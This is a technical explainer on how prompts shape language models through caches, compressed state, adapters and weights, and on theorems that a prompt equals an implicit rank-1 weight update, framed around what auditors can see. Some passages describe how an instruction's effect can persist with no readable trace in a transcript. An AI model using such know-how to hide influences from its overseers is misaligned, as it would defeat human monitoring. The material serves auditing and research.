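# How prompts influence language models through internal state, and what this means for monitoring

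## Where a prompt's influence can be stored

A prompt is text that a person or program gives a language model to get a response. The model converts the text into numbers and computes its answer from them. Most systems soon discard the numbers and keep the text in a log. Other systems keep numbers derived from the prompt and discard the text, so the prompt continues to influence answers even though nobody can look it up. This matters for monitoring because language models are usually supervised by a person or another program that reads their inputs and outputs.

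### How a model processes a prompt

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate step, called sampling, picks one, and the program appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

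The context is all the text the model has for one response. It often includes text the user never sees. At OpenAI, it starts with a hidden system message from the company, followed by definitions of the tools the model may use, the application developer's instructions, and then the conversation.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that define it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion of them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the normal order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A deployed model's weights stay fixed while people talk to it and change when the developer releases an update. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from a particular context. Each token has its own list of activations, called a vector, which passes through the model's layers.

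Each block in that stack has two main parts, an attention layer and an MLP, or feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes three vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the current token and those before it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds up the values, weighted by those proportions. The MLP "processes just one token" (Rose-Hulman teaching slides, 2025). It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix.

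Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its activations depend only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change the keys and values of the earlier text. A server can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

Low-rank matrices are useful for describing changes to the weights. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and in a rank-1 matrix every row is a multiple of a single row. For example, multiplying the row (4, 5) by each entry of the column (1, 2, 3) gives a matrix with the rows (4, 5), (8, 10) and (12, 15), so the column and the row define the whole matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a vector gives the column, scaled by how strongly the vector lines up with the row. A rank-r matrix is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, and "low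 rank" means that r is small compared with the size of the matrix.

An update to a large weight matrix takes little storage if it has low rank. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze a model's weight matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has low rank. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. In GPT-3, a full square matrix of width 12,288 has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 update to it takes 24,576 numbers, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank 4, adapting only two kinds of attention matrix reduced the file to store from 350 GB to 35 MB. This file is called a LoRA adapter, and an operator can attach it to the model, remove it or swap it for another.

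*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt's effect on a given token in a transformer block equals that of a rank-1 change to the MLP weights, although the weights don't actually change.

### One instruction in five places

Suppose a company runs a travel assistant on somebody else's model and wants it to "give all distances in kilometres".

The simplest way is to write that sentence into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. It then appears in the transcript, the stored text of the context and the model's outputs, if the log includes the system prompt as well as the chat. The application sends the sentence again with every message. If the company deletes it, the model no longer receives the instruction when it writes the next response, but it may continue to use kilometres because its earlier answers in the conversation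 did.

While the model processes those words, it computes keys and values for them, and the server may keep these in the KV cache. OpenAI's cache holds these arrays of numbers, "not the tokens themselves". Above the first layer, the keys and values of later tokens are computed from activations that attention has already mixed with the instruction's, so erasing the entries for the five words would not erase their influence on the rest. Providers avoid this problem by reusing a cache only up to the first point where the new context differs from the old one, so if the instruction changes, nothing cached after it can be reused.

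Caches are short-lived. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes, or one hour for a higher price, and each use renews it. On OpenAI's newer models, developers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, though OpenAI may keep entries longer. Some older models keep them for up to 24 hours. Losing the cache only makes processing slower and more expensive. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that without a cache, the service would process the full history again on every turn.

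Long conversations can require another kind of store, because a context has a maximum length. OpenAI offers developers "compaction", which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with an encrypted item that takes up fewer tokens. Developers can then drop the older material. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable" but also calls it a summary, so encryption may be the main thing that stops a person from reading it. Whether the kilometre instruction ends up in the item depends on how it arrived. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stayed word for word, while the model's replies and tool results went into the encrypted item. Under that rule, the instruction would remain readable if a traveller had typed it, but not if it came from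 a web page the model had opened. Researchers have also built other compressed states, including shortened KV caches and small sets of trained vectors.

The company could also stop sending the sentence. It would collect answers that the model gave with the sentence in the prompt, train an adapter until the model gave the same answers without the sentence, and attach the adapter. This is called context distillation. Networks called hypernetworks can now produce an adapter directly from a document. The preference for kilometres is then stored in B and A for as long as the adapter stays attached.

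Finally, the change can go into the base weights. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can add BA to W₀ once and store the sum, so the model runs as fast as it did before. Subtracting BA restores W₀, but only someone who still has BA or a copy of W₀ can do this. Ordinary training can also alter the base weights, and some experimental models update part of their weights on their input while they run. Removal is much harder here. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document that a system looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring an earlier copy does work, but it also erases everything else the model has learned since.

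| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | What deletes it | Can someone recompute it from the text? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The sentence itself | As long as someone keeps the log | Deleting the text | It is the text | Yes, as words |
| KV cache | Keys and values for the sentence and the tokens after it | Anthropic: 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by use. OpenAI: at least 30 minutes or 12 hours on newer models | Expiry | Yes, with the same weights | No |
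| Compressed state | For example, an encrypted item in place of earlier context | As long as the application keeps passing it back | Leaving it out of the next request | Only if the original text survives, and perhaps not exactly | No |
| Adapter | Two thin matrices for each adapted layer | Until the operator detaches it | Detaching it and deleting the file | Only by repeating the training on the original text | No |
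| Base weights | A change spread over the model's own matrices | Until another version replaces them | Restoring an earlier copy | Only by repeating the training on the original text | No |

### Chatbot memory and document retrieval

Many chatbots have a feature called memory, in which the application saves notes about the user and puts the relevant ones into the context of later conversations. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), this feature almost never changes the model's weights, although its name suggests that the model itself changes.

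OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory wrote down facts during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes its own notes, and in 2026 it rebuilt the system around that process. OpenAI says information from old conversations "may be added to new ones", so a traveller who once asked for kilometres may get them in a new chat months later. Deleting the old chat does not remove the preference if it has become a saved memory, which the user has to delete separately.

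Document retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), works in much the same way. A program searches a collection of files for passages relevant to the question and pastes them into the context. Loomba and Leong see memory as similar, except that a memory system must also decide what to save and what is out of date. In their example of a mistake, a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the system wrongly records that the user no longer has the allergy. Someone can search the storage and correct or delete the false note, which is much easier than correcting a false belief in the weights.

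Memory adds text to the context that may not appear in the chat window. Someone who wants to know why a new conversation uses kilometres needs to see the context the model received. ChatGPT shows users a summary of their memories, which is useful for checking them but may not match word for word the text used for a given response.

### Complete and readable records

A stored record is complete if someone who has it could recompute the model's state, and readable if a person can tell from it what the model took from its context. These two properties are easy to confuse.

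With frozen weights, a full transcript is in principle a complete record, because the tokens and weights determine the activations. Sampling adds chance only in the choice of tokens, which the transcript records. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a company is running the model it claims to run. The verifier runs the prompt and finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass to get the activations at every position. It needs the random seed, which determines the chance draws, only if it also tests whether the model would have picked those tokens. With the seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

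The mismatches come from rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a busy server changes the order depending on how many requests it is processing together. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token so that none was chosen at random, and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. vLLM's *Batch invariance* documents a similar setting in widely used open-source software, so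 operators can get exact replay on supported hardware.

A successful replay confirms that the text and the activations belong together, but it does not prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could make up an answer, run it through the model and hand over activations that match perfectly.

A prompt can also be worked out from the activations it produces. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard training, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from the activations at each position. It works from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the recorded activations. Exceptions can arise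 when someone rounds a model's numbers coarsely or deliberately gives two tokens identical vectors, but in the models they tested, text and activations carried the same information.

Recovering the prompt from the activations doesn't show how the prompt affected the model, and an auditor with the transcript already has the text. The transcript can also be hard to interpret. Suppose the travel company leaves out the instruction and supplies forty sample answers that all happen to use kilometres. The model may well start using them too. The transcript would be complete, but no sentence in it would state the rule, so a person looking through the samples for something else could easily miss it.

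The transcript is no longer a complete record once the instruction's text is gone but its effect remains. Suppose the company has trained the instruction into an adapter and removed it from the system prompt. A traveller asks how far Lyon is from Geneva and gets an answer in kilometres. Someone reading the transcript would probably attribute the kilometres to the place names. Replaying the transcript on the base model would give different activations from those behind the answer, and recomputing the original ones requires the adapter file. Adding that file would make the record complete again, but the part that explains the kilometres would be two matrices. After compaction, the missing piece is the encrypted item, which the developer can pass back to the model but cannot read. If the adapter is merged into the base weights, there is no separate file to request, and a log that records the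 model's name but not the exact version of its weights would miss the change.

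## How a prompt is equivalent to a change in the weights

Dherin and colleagues proved that a prompt is equivalent to a rank-1 change in the model's weights. This weight update is implicit, meaning that the model never carries it out. Their paper, published in July 2025 and revised in June 2026, gives a formula for the change and proves it in a few lines of algebra. The formula gives a change that is exact for one token, and another token generally needs a different change.

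### What the prompt adds to a token

Take one transformer block and one token, x, that comes after a context C. The attention layer mixes information from C into x and produces a vector, A(C, x). If someone deletes the context, the only token left to attend to is x itself, and the layer produces another vector of the same length, A(x), or a for short. The difference between the two is the context vector:

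δ = A(C, x) − A(x)

It contains everything that attention brought to x from the context in this block.

In the simplest version of the block, the MLP's only input is the output of the attention layer. The MLP multiplies that vector by its first weight matrix, W, adds a fixed vector b (called a bias), and passes the result through the rest of its computation, f. The block therefore computes f(W(a + δ) + b) with the context and f(Wa + b) without it.

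Dherin and colleagues define a contextual block as an MLP preceded by a layer that accepts a vector either alone or together with a context. Attention layers qualify, and so do recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. The proof uses only the fact that the context changes the vector that reaches the MLP, so it doesn't depend on the queries, keys and values inside attention.

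### Deriving the smallest patch

Suppose that someone deletes the context and wants to change W so that the block still gives the same output. The attention layer now supplies a instead of a + δ. The new matrix, W + ΔW, must turn a into what W made of a + δ:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

ΔW a = Wδ

This is the matching condition. If it holds, f receives the same numbers as before and gives the same output, however complicated f is.

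Many matrices meet the condition. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest one, measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It is easiest to find row by row. The condition fixes the dot product of each row with a (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The shortest vector with a given dot product with a points along a, because any part at right angles to a would make it longer without changing the product. So every row of ΔW is a multiple of a. For row i, the multiple is the i-th entry of Wδ divided by ‖a‖², the squared length of a. Stacking the rows gives

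ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the token patch for x. It is a column, Wδ, times a row, aᵀ, so it has rank 1. It requires only that a is not zero, since every matrix maps the zero vector to zero.

Multiplying the patch by another vector u gives Wδ times (a·u)/‖a‖². If u is at right angles to a, this is zero, and the patched matrix gives the same output for u as W does. The space has thousands of dimensions, but the patch affects a vector only through its component along a.

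In the theorem, "smallest" means smallest among the changes that match every entry of the first multiplication's result. Many MLPs set negative entries to zero right after this multiplication, so a change that got only the positive entries right could be smaller and still give the same output.

### An example with small numbers

Suppose the prompt tells the travel assistant to give distances in kilometres, and a traveller's question contains the tokens "Lyon" and "far". This example uses invented vectors with two entries each. The matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), so multiplying a vector by W keeps the first entry and triples the second.

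For "Lyon", attention produces a = (2, 0) without the instruction and (2, 1) with it, so δ = (0, 1). With the instruction, W turns (2, 1) into (2, 3). The patch is the column Wδ = (0, 3) times the row (2, 0), divided by ‖a‖² = 4, which gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1.5, 0). Adding the patch to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1.5, 3). Without the instruction, this patched matrix turns (2, 0) into (2, 3), the same result that W produces with the instruction.

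For "far", suppose that a = (0, 2) and δ is again (0, 1). With the instruction, attention produces (0, 3), which W turns into (0, 9). The matrix patched for "Lyon" turns (0, 2) into (0, 6), the same result as W without a patch, because (0, 2) is at right angles to (2, 0). The patch therefore misses the instruction's effect on "far". A patch calculated for "far" has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1.5), and brings the result to (0, 9).

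Adding the two patches gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), which works for both tokens because each patch has no effect on the other token's vector. But it fails if "Geneva" has a = (2, 2) and the same δ, because the correct result is (2, 9) and the combined patch gives (2, 12). A single matrix can meet the condition exactly for as many tokens as the vectors have entries, provided that no token's vector is a combination of the others. With more tokens, it will usually be wrong for at least one, although *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) uses least squares to fit one fixed matrix to many tokens approximately.

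The example is also easier than the real case because all three tokens have the same δ. In a real model, each token has its own query and draws on different parts of the prompt, so both a and δ vary from token to token.

### Other changes with the same effect

The token patch is one of infinitely many changes that give the same result, because adding any matrix that sends a to zero makes no difference. Dherin and colleagues prove that the row of a rank-1 patch can be any vector w whose dot product with a is not zero, not just a itself. The change is then (Wδ)wᵀ/(w·a). The combined patch for "Lyon" and "far" is one example, with w = (1, 1).

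Adding Wδ to the bias b also gives f the same input, without changing W. In the example, this means adding (0, 3) to W's output. That gives the correct result for "Lyon", "far" and "Geneva", but only because all three share the same δ.

The formula can also absorb part of a context, such as the system prompt, and keep the rest, such as the traveller's question, as text. In that case, a is the attention output with the remaining text rather than with no text. Dherin and colleagues use this to absorb a prompt one token at a time, calculating each patch on top of the last. After n tokens, the total change can have rank up to n, but the output for x is the same as with the single rank-1 patch. In a separate calculation, they start from the original weights each time and find the patch for longer and longer stretches of the prompt. From one stretch to the next, the patch changes by a step that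 has the form of gradient descent, the usual method of training.

An auditor therefore needs a rule for selecting one weight change before calling it "the" change equivalent to a prompt. The patch also adds nothing to a full transcript, since anyone with the transcript and the weights can compute every patch, and each is only a column and a row of numbers.

### When one matrix holds the whole context

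In some models, a single fixed change can replace a prompt exactly for all later tokens. These models use linear attention. Standard attention turns its scores into proportions with softmax, a function that makes each token's share depend on the scores of all the others. In its simplest form, linear attention skips that step and uses the scores directly. For a query q, the output is

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …

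with one term for each token's key k and value v. Since q appears in every term in the same way, it can move outside the sum. The output equals qᵀM, where M = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + … is a matrix that doesn't depend on the query.

Suppose a context has two tokens, with keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values (2, 0) and (0, 1). Then M has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The query (1, 0) scores 1 against both keys, so the output is the sum of both values, (2, 1), which is also qᵀM. The query (0, 1) scores 0 and 1, so the output is (0, 1), which again equals qᵀM. Every other query is a weighted sum of these two, and both calculations are linear in the query, so they agree for every query.

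Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used this to build prompts into a model in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*. Text that follows a prompt adds its own terms to M but doesn't change the prompt's terms, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. So Chen and colleagues calculate the prompt's share of M, add it to the attention layer as an extra bias, and delete the prompt. The layer then gives the same output as it did with the prompt, whatever text follows. The method extends to a wider family of linearised models if they encode positions relative to one another. The extra terms come to about 1% of the model's parameters, and an operator can add the terms for several prompts together or remove them to restore the original model.

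They also showed that changing only the matrices that compute keys and values, without the extra term, generally fails. If the input is all zeros, any new matrices will produce keys and values that are all zeros, so M is zero. But the prompt's share of M, which the new matrices were supposed to reproduce, isn't zero.

Dherin and colleagues contrast their theorem with this result, saying that MLP weights can absorb a context exactly while attention weights can't. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues wanted one change that would work for every input, while a token patch only has to work for one token. A single change to an MLP matrix also fails to work for every input, as "Geneva" shows in the example above.

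With standard attention, q is inside the softmax and cannot be factored out of the sum, so no such matrix M exists. Chen and colleagues tried an approximate conversion on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with standard attention, and found that it kept some but not all of the information in the prompt.

M also has the same size whether it summarises ten tokens or ten thousand. In a single layer without position information, swapping two tokens in the prompt leaves M unchanged. An operator who keeps M and deletes the prompt can still run the model exactly as before, but may be unable to recover the prompt.

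### Residual connections and normalisation

The block in the derivation omits the residual connections, or skip connections, of real transformers, which add a layer's input to its output. A real block adds x to attention's output, feeds the sum to the MLP, and then adds the same sum to the MLP's output. The instruction about kilometres therefore reaches the next block both through the MLP and around it. A patch to W corrects the route through the MLP, but the vector that goes around it still lacks δ.

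In the original transformer design, the MLP finishes by adding another bias, b′. Dherin and colleagues add δ to b′ to make up the shortfall. This has the same effect as adding a vector directly to the activations, which other researchers do to make a model perform a task without showing it examples.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that the 2025 version of the theorem still didn't fit the blocks in practical use. Its MLP received the output of attention without x added to it, and the block had no layer normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales the entries of a vector to a standard mean and spread. They wrote the patch in a form that covers these cases. Let f be the complete input to the MLP without the context and g the complete input with it (this f is a vector, unlike the function above). Then

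ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

Normalisation isn't linear, so g − f no longer equals δ. But the derivation doesn't depend on where g and f came from, so we can run the block both ways, record what reaches the MLP each time, and subtract. The bias b′ changes by the difference between the two vectors that bypass the MLP. Innocenti and Achour's version fits blocks that normalise a vector before each layer, which is the standard order in large language models. The 2026 revision by Dherin and colleagues handles residual connections with the normalisation after each addition.

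Innocenti and Achour also extended the result from the last token to every position in the text. Their formula for an earlier position still starts from the last token alone, so the patch has to make up for the difference between the last token and the token at that position, as well as for the missing context. In a small model, they compared the directions of the patches for different positions. Positions with similar patches in one block generally had similar patches in the others, so patches for different tokens are related. But the last token's patches in different blocks showed no consistent relation to each other.

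### Gemma, Llama and mixtures of experts

Many recent models have no biases to add δ to. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for Gemma, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download.

A Gemma block normalises v, the vector that comes out of attention and its residual connection, to get z. It multiplies z by each of two matrices, W_gate and W_up, applies a non-linear function to the first product, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. It then multiplies the result by a third matrix, W_down, normalises the output, multiplies each entry by a trained number from a scale vector m, and adds v. With the context present, the vectors v and z are written v_C and z_C.

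The repair first applies rank-1 patches to W_gate and W_up, from the same formula as before, so that the MLP computes the same internal result, h, from z as it does from z_C with the prompt. The route around the MLP still carries v instead of v_C. Since the block multiplies h by m just before adding it to v, increasing m by (v_C − v)/h, entry by entry, supplies the missing v_C − v. This works only if no entry of h is zero.

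Goldwaser and colleagues then reduced the requirements for any architecture to two. The inner part of the MLP must be input-controllable, meaning that for any change in its input, some change to its parameters has the same effect. The outer part must be output-controllable, meaning that for any chosen vector, some change to its parameters adds that vector to its output. If both requirements hold and the vectors involved aren't zero, an exact patch exists.

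| Type of block | Change that restores the MLP's internal result | Change that restores the route around the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Rank-1 patch to the first matrix | Shift in the last bias |
| Gemma | Rank-1 patches to W_gate and W_up | Change to the scale vector m |
| Llama | Rank-1 patches to the input matrices | Rank-1 patch to the last matrix |
| Mixtral (mixture of experts) | Rank-1 patches to the input matrices | Change to the output of each active expert |
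| GPT-J (parallel block) | None | Change to the MLP's output |

In a mixture of experts, the block contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token and assigns each a weight. To add a vector δ to the combined output, Goldwaser and colleagues change each active expert so that it adds δ divided by the sum of the active experts' weights. If two experts have weights 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is one, so each adds δ to its own output, and their weighted contributions of 0.7δ and 0.3δ add up to δ. The router also starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so the usual input patch can make it select the same experts as it would with the prompt.

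In GPT-J, attention and the MLP both take x as input in parallel, and the block adds their outputs. Within that block, the context doesn't affect the MLP's input, so a weight change can't work by correcting that input. It has to make the MLP's output include everything that attention contributed.

An exact patch may be impossible if a block normalises the output of its MLP and then applies a fixed scale rather than a trainable one. Normalisation fixes the typical size of the entries, so the output can't be longer than √d times the largest number in the scale, where d is the number of entries. Changing the weights further upstream can therefore move the output by at most twice that length. The difference caused by attention has no such limit, and if it is larger, no patch can make up for it. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no model in use with this design.

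### Patching a whole network

Every block after the first also needs its own patch. With the first block patched, the second receives the same vector for "Lyon" as it would with the instruction in the prompt. But the attention layers in the second and later blocks would normally attend to the instruction's tokens again, and these are missing.

The proof for the full network goes up the stack one block at a time. If the input to a block is the same as in the original run, the single-block theorem supplies a patch that makes its output the same, and this output is the input to the next block. Goldwaser and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm:

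1. Run the original model with the full context and record the vector that each block produces for the current token.
2. Start again with only the current token. For the first block, calculate the patch that turns this input into the recorded output, and apply it.
3. Run the patched block and pass its actual output to the next block. Calculate that block's patch from this input, and continue to the top.

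Using the actual output in step 3 keeps rounding errors from building up. If the first block's output is slightly off, the patch for the second block starts from that output and corrects the error.

In principle, changing only the last block could reproduce the effect of the whole prompt, since only that block's output determines the next token. When the researchers tried this on Gemma, accuracy fell, but spreading the change over a few blocks gave good results. Concentrating the change in the last blocks also required changes to the scale vector several orders of magnitude larger, which is one reason they patch every block. They prefer rank-1 changes because those are the smallest modification to a matrix and the easiest to study. They also prefer to change matrices rather than the scale vector, because a rank-1 patch to a matrix affects only inputs with a component in one direction, while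 a change in scale affects every input.

### Numerical checks

Since the equivalence is exact in theory, experiments can only uncover mistakes in the code, rounding errors, and models that don't meet the assumptions. The first tests used small transformers trained on linear regression. Each prompt contained a list of points with their answers, followed by a new point without one. A hidden rule produced the answers by multiplying each of the point's two coordinates by its own random number and adding the results. Every prompt used a new pair of numbers, so the last point alone contained no information about the rule. A model that saw only this point needed the patch to supply the rule in order to answer correctly.

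In 2025, Dherin and colleagues tested a single block without residual connections and found that the error with the examples in the prompt was nearly indistinguishable from the error with the patched weights throughout training. For the 2026 revision, they used ten blocks with residual connections, normalisation and eight attention heads each. The outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶, as expected from rounding. Innocenti and Achour got a close match in every block of a five-block model. When they added normalisation before each layer, the model had trouble learning the task, but the equality still held. The theorem applies to whatever a model computes from its prompt, even if the answer is wrong.

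Goldwaser and colleagues then tested real language models, the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 that are trained to follow instructions. In the main test, the prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model had the prompt in its context, while the patched model received only the latest token at each step. Before each new token, the researchers calculated new patches that absorbed the prompt and everything written so far. Each model always chose its most probable token. If the choices differed, the researchers recorded a mismatch and continued both runs with the original model's token, so one mismatch couldn't cause others.

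With 32-bit numbers, every token matched. The two models' probabilities for all the other possible tokens were also almost identical. Four further prompts gave the same result, including requests for a haiku about three siblings and a text without the letter "e". The original model used the letter anyway, and so did the patched model. The method also worked on the 4-billion-parameter model when the context contained an image.

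Most models run in lower precision to save memory and time, often in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format, the patched Gemma chose the same token as the original only 87.5% of the time. The main cause is the division by h in the change to the scale vector. Suppose one entry of h is 0.001 and the missing amount is 0.5, so the scale has to increase by 500. If rounding turns 0.001 into 0.0011, the block adds 0.55 instead of 0.5. Such errors occur in many entries and in every layer.

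To avoid this, Goldwaser and colleagues make most of the change in W_down. They calculate the vector that would come closest to the desired output after normalisation and scaling, then give W_down a rank-1 patch that produces that vector. Vectors that differ only in length look the same after normalisation, so they require the new vector to keep the root-mean-square size of the original. That leaves a single best solution, which a simple numerical search can find. The scale vector then only has to correct the small remaining error. Dividing this small error by a small number does much less damage, and agreement in bfloat16 rose to 100%.

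Falcon-7B, another open model, doesn't normalise the output of its MLP, so its patches don't involve this division. It matched every token in bfloat16 without the remedy.

All of these runs needed the prompt. For every token, the algorithm first runs the original model on the full context, so the patches save no computation. Keeping one token's patches for the rest of the text would not work, because the new tokens would pass through weights fitted to a different token. This would change their keys and values, which Goldwaser and colleagues note disrupts the text that follows.

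## Whether the weights change when a model reads a prompt

The weights of a standard deployed transformer do not change when it reads a prompt. Dherin and colleagues call the token patch "implicit" because it belongs to a different calculation that would give the same output but is "never performed on the hardware". The context vector δ doesn't appear in an ordinary run either, because it is the difference between two runs.

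So if the travel company starts a new conversation without the kilometre instruction, the model retains no trace of it. The instruction also has no effect on other customers using the same weights at the same time. Running the same text through the same weights reproduces the state, apart from rounding differences. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) calls this kind of learning ephemeral because it exists only in activations and attention, and contrasts it with experimental transformers that persistently change some of their weights.

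Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that mathematically it does, although the model doesn't explicitly encode what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt.

A stronger reading of "implicit weight update" is that the model trains itself on its prompt. The stored weights would stay fixed, but the layers would carry out the steps of a training procedure in the activations. This would matter for monitoring because a training procedure has an objective, which an auditor would want to know.

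### Evidence that models train themselves on their prompts

Gradient descent measures a model's error on some examples, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Attention can do the same thing in a simple case. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, the input (1, 0) with the answer 2 and the input (0, 1) with the answer 3, followed by the input (1, 1) with no answer. The hidden rule multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results, so the right answer is 5.

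Gradient descent on the squared error can start from the weights (0, 0). Each example then moves the weights in the direction of its input, in proportion to its answer. After one step of size one half, the weights are (1, 1.5), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 2.5, halfway to the right answer. A linear attention layer gives the same prediction if its keys are the example inputs, its values are half of each answer, and its query is (1, 1). Both scores are 1, so the output is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The two methods agree for any examples because both add up half of each answer, weighted by the dot product of that example's input with the new input.

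von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a linear attention layer can have weights that do this. They then trained such layers on random regression problems and found that the layers made the same errors as one step of gradient descent. The trained weights also matched the ones in the proof, after allowing for rescalings that make no difference. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they had learned to adjust their steps to the shape of the error.

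This is also the only setting in which token patches match ordinary training exactly. Dherin and colleagues chose similar attention weights, reduced the MLP to a single linear layer, and used a prompt made of inputs and answers. The implicit updates then added up to one step of gradient descent on the squared error over all the examples. This proves that a model could work this way if training found those weights. They say an exact comparison appears intractable for general non-linear architectures.

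Standard transformers seem to do something else, even on regression. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers of up to 16 layers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. On data without noise, the predictions matched ordinary least squares, which calculates the best weights directly, much more closely than they matched one step of gradient descent. The best match changed with the model's depth and the noise in the data, and large models came close to the best possible statistical estimate. The researchers could also decode the weights of a small regression model from the activations in the later layers. So these transformers built a temporary model from the prompt and stored it in their activations.

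In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to language models. If we drop softmax from attention, each example in the prompt adds a rank-1 matrix to the one the layer would otherwise apply, just as a training example adds a rank-1 change to a linear layer. They called in-context learning "implicit finetuning" and tested the idea on two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared each model with up to 32 examples in its prompt to the same model with its key and value matrices trained on those examples and none in the prompt.

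On average, the two prompted models got 86% and 89% of the answers that training had corrected right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompted models got most answers right anyway. On one set of film reviews, the smaller prompted model was right on 92.7% of all reviews and 91.8% of those where training had corrected the answer. Prompting and training also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarities were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes and 1 for identical directions.

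Dherin and colleagues later compared the implicit updates with real training steps. They gave a transformer a growing list of regression examples, calculated the implicit update for each length, and separately trained the MLP weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error at a similar rate, and the updates pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence than the algebra alone, but the model was trained only on regression problems. Innocenti and Achour left to future work the analysis of implicit updates in models trained on language, and the experiments on Gemma checked only that the outputs matched.

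### Tests on pretrained language models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison by Dai and colleagues on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added an untrained network as a control. When they compared the changes in attention outputs, the trained and untrained networks both had an average similarity of about 0.09 over five datasets. Because the untrained network can't learn in context, this similarity is poor evidence about how in-context learning works. On a second measure, based on where the attention went, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on three of the five datasets.

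Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to the same length before subtracting the original output from the changed one. If the changes are large, part of the original vector remains in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way, higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported.

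One reason to expect prompting to differ from ordinary training is that, when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. In ordinary training, the change to a layer also depends on the layers above, because the error comes from the final output. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that turns each layer's output directly into a prediction and trains that layer alone. The average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They rejected only the strong claim that prompting imitates training of the model itself, so a looser correspondence could still hold.

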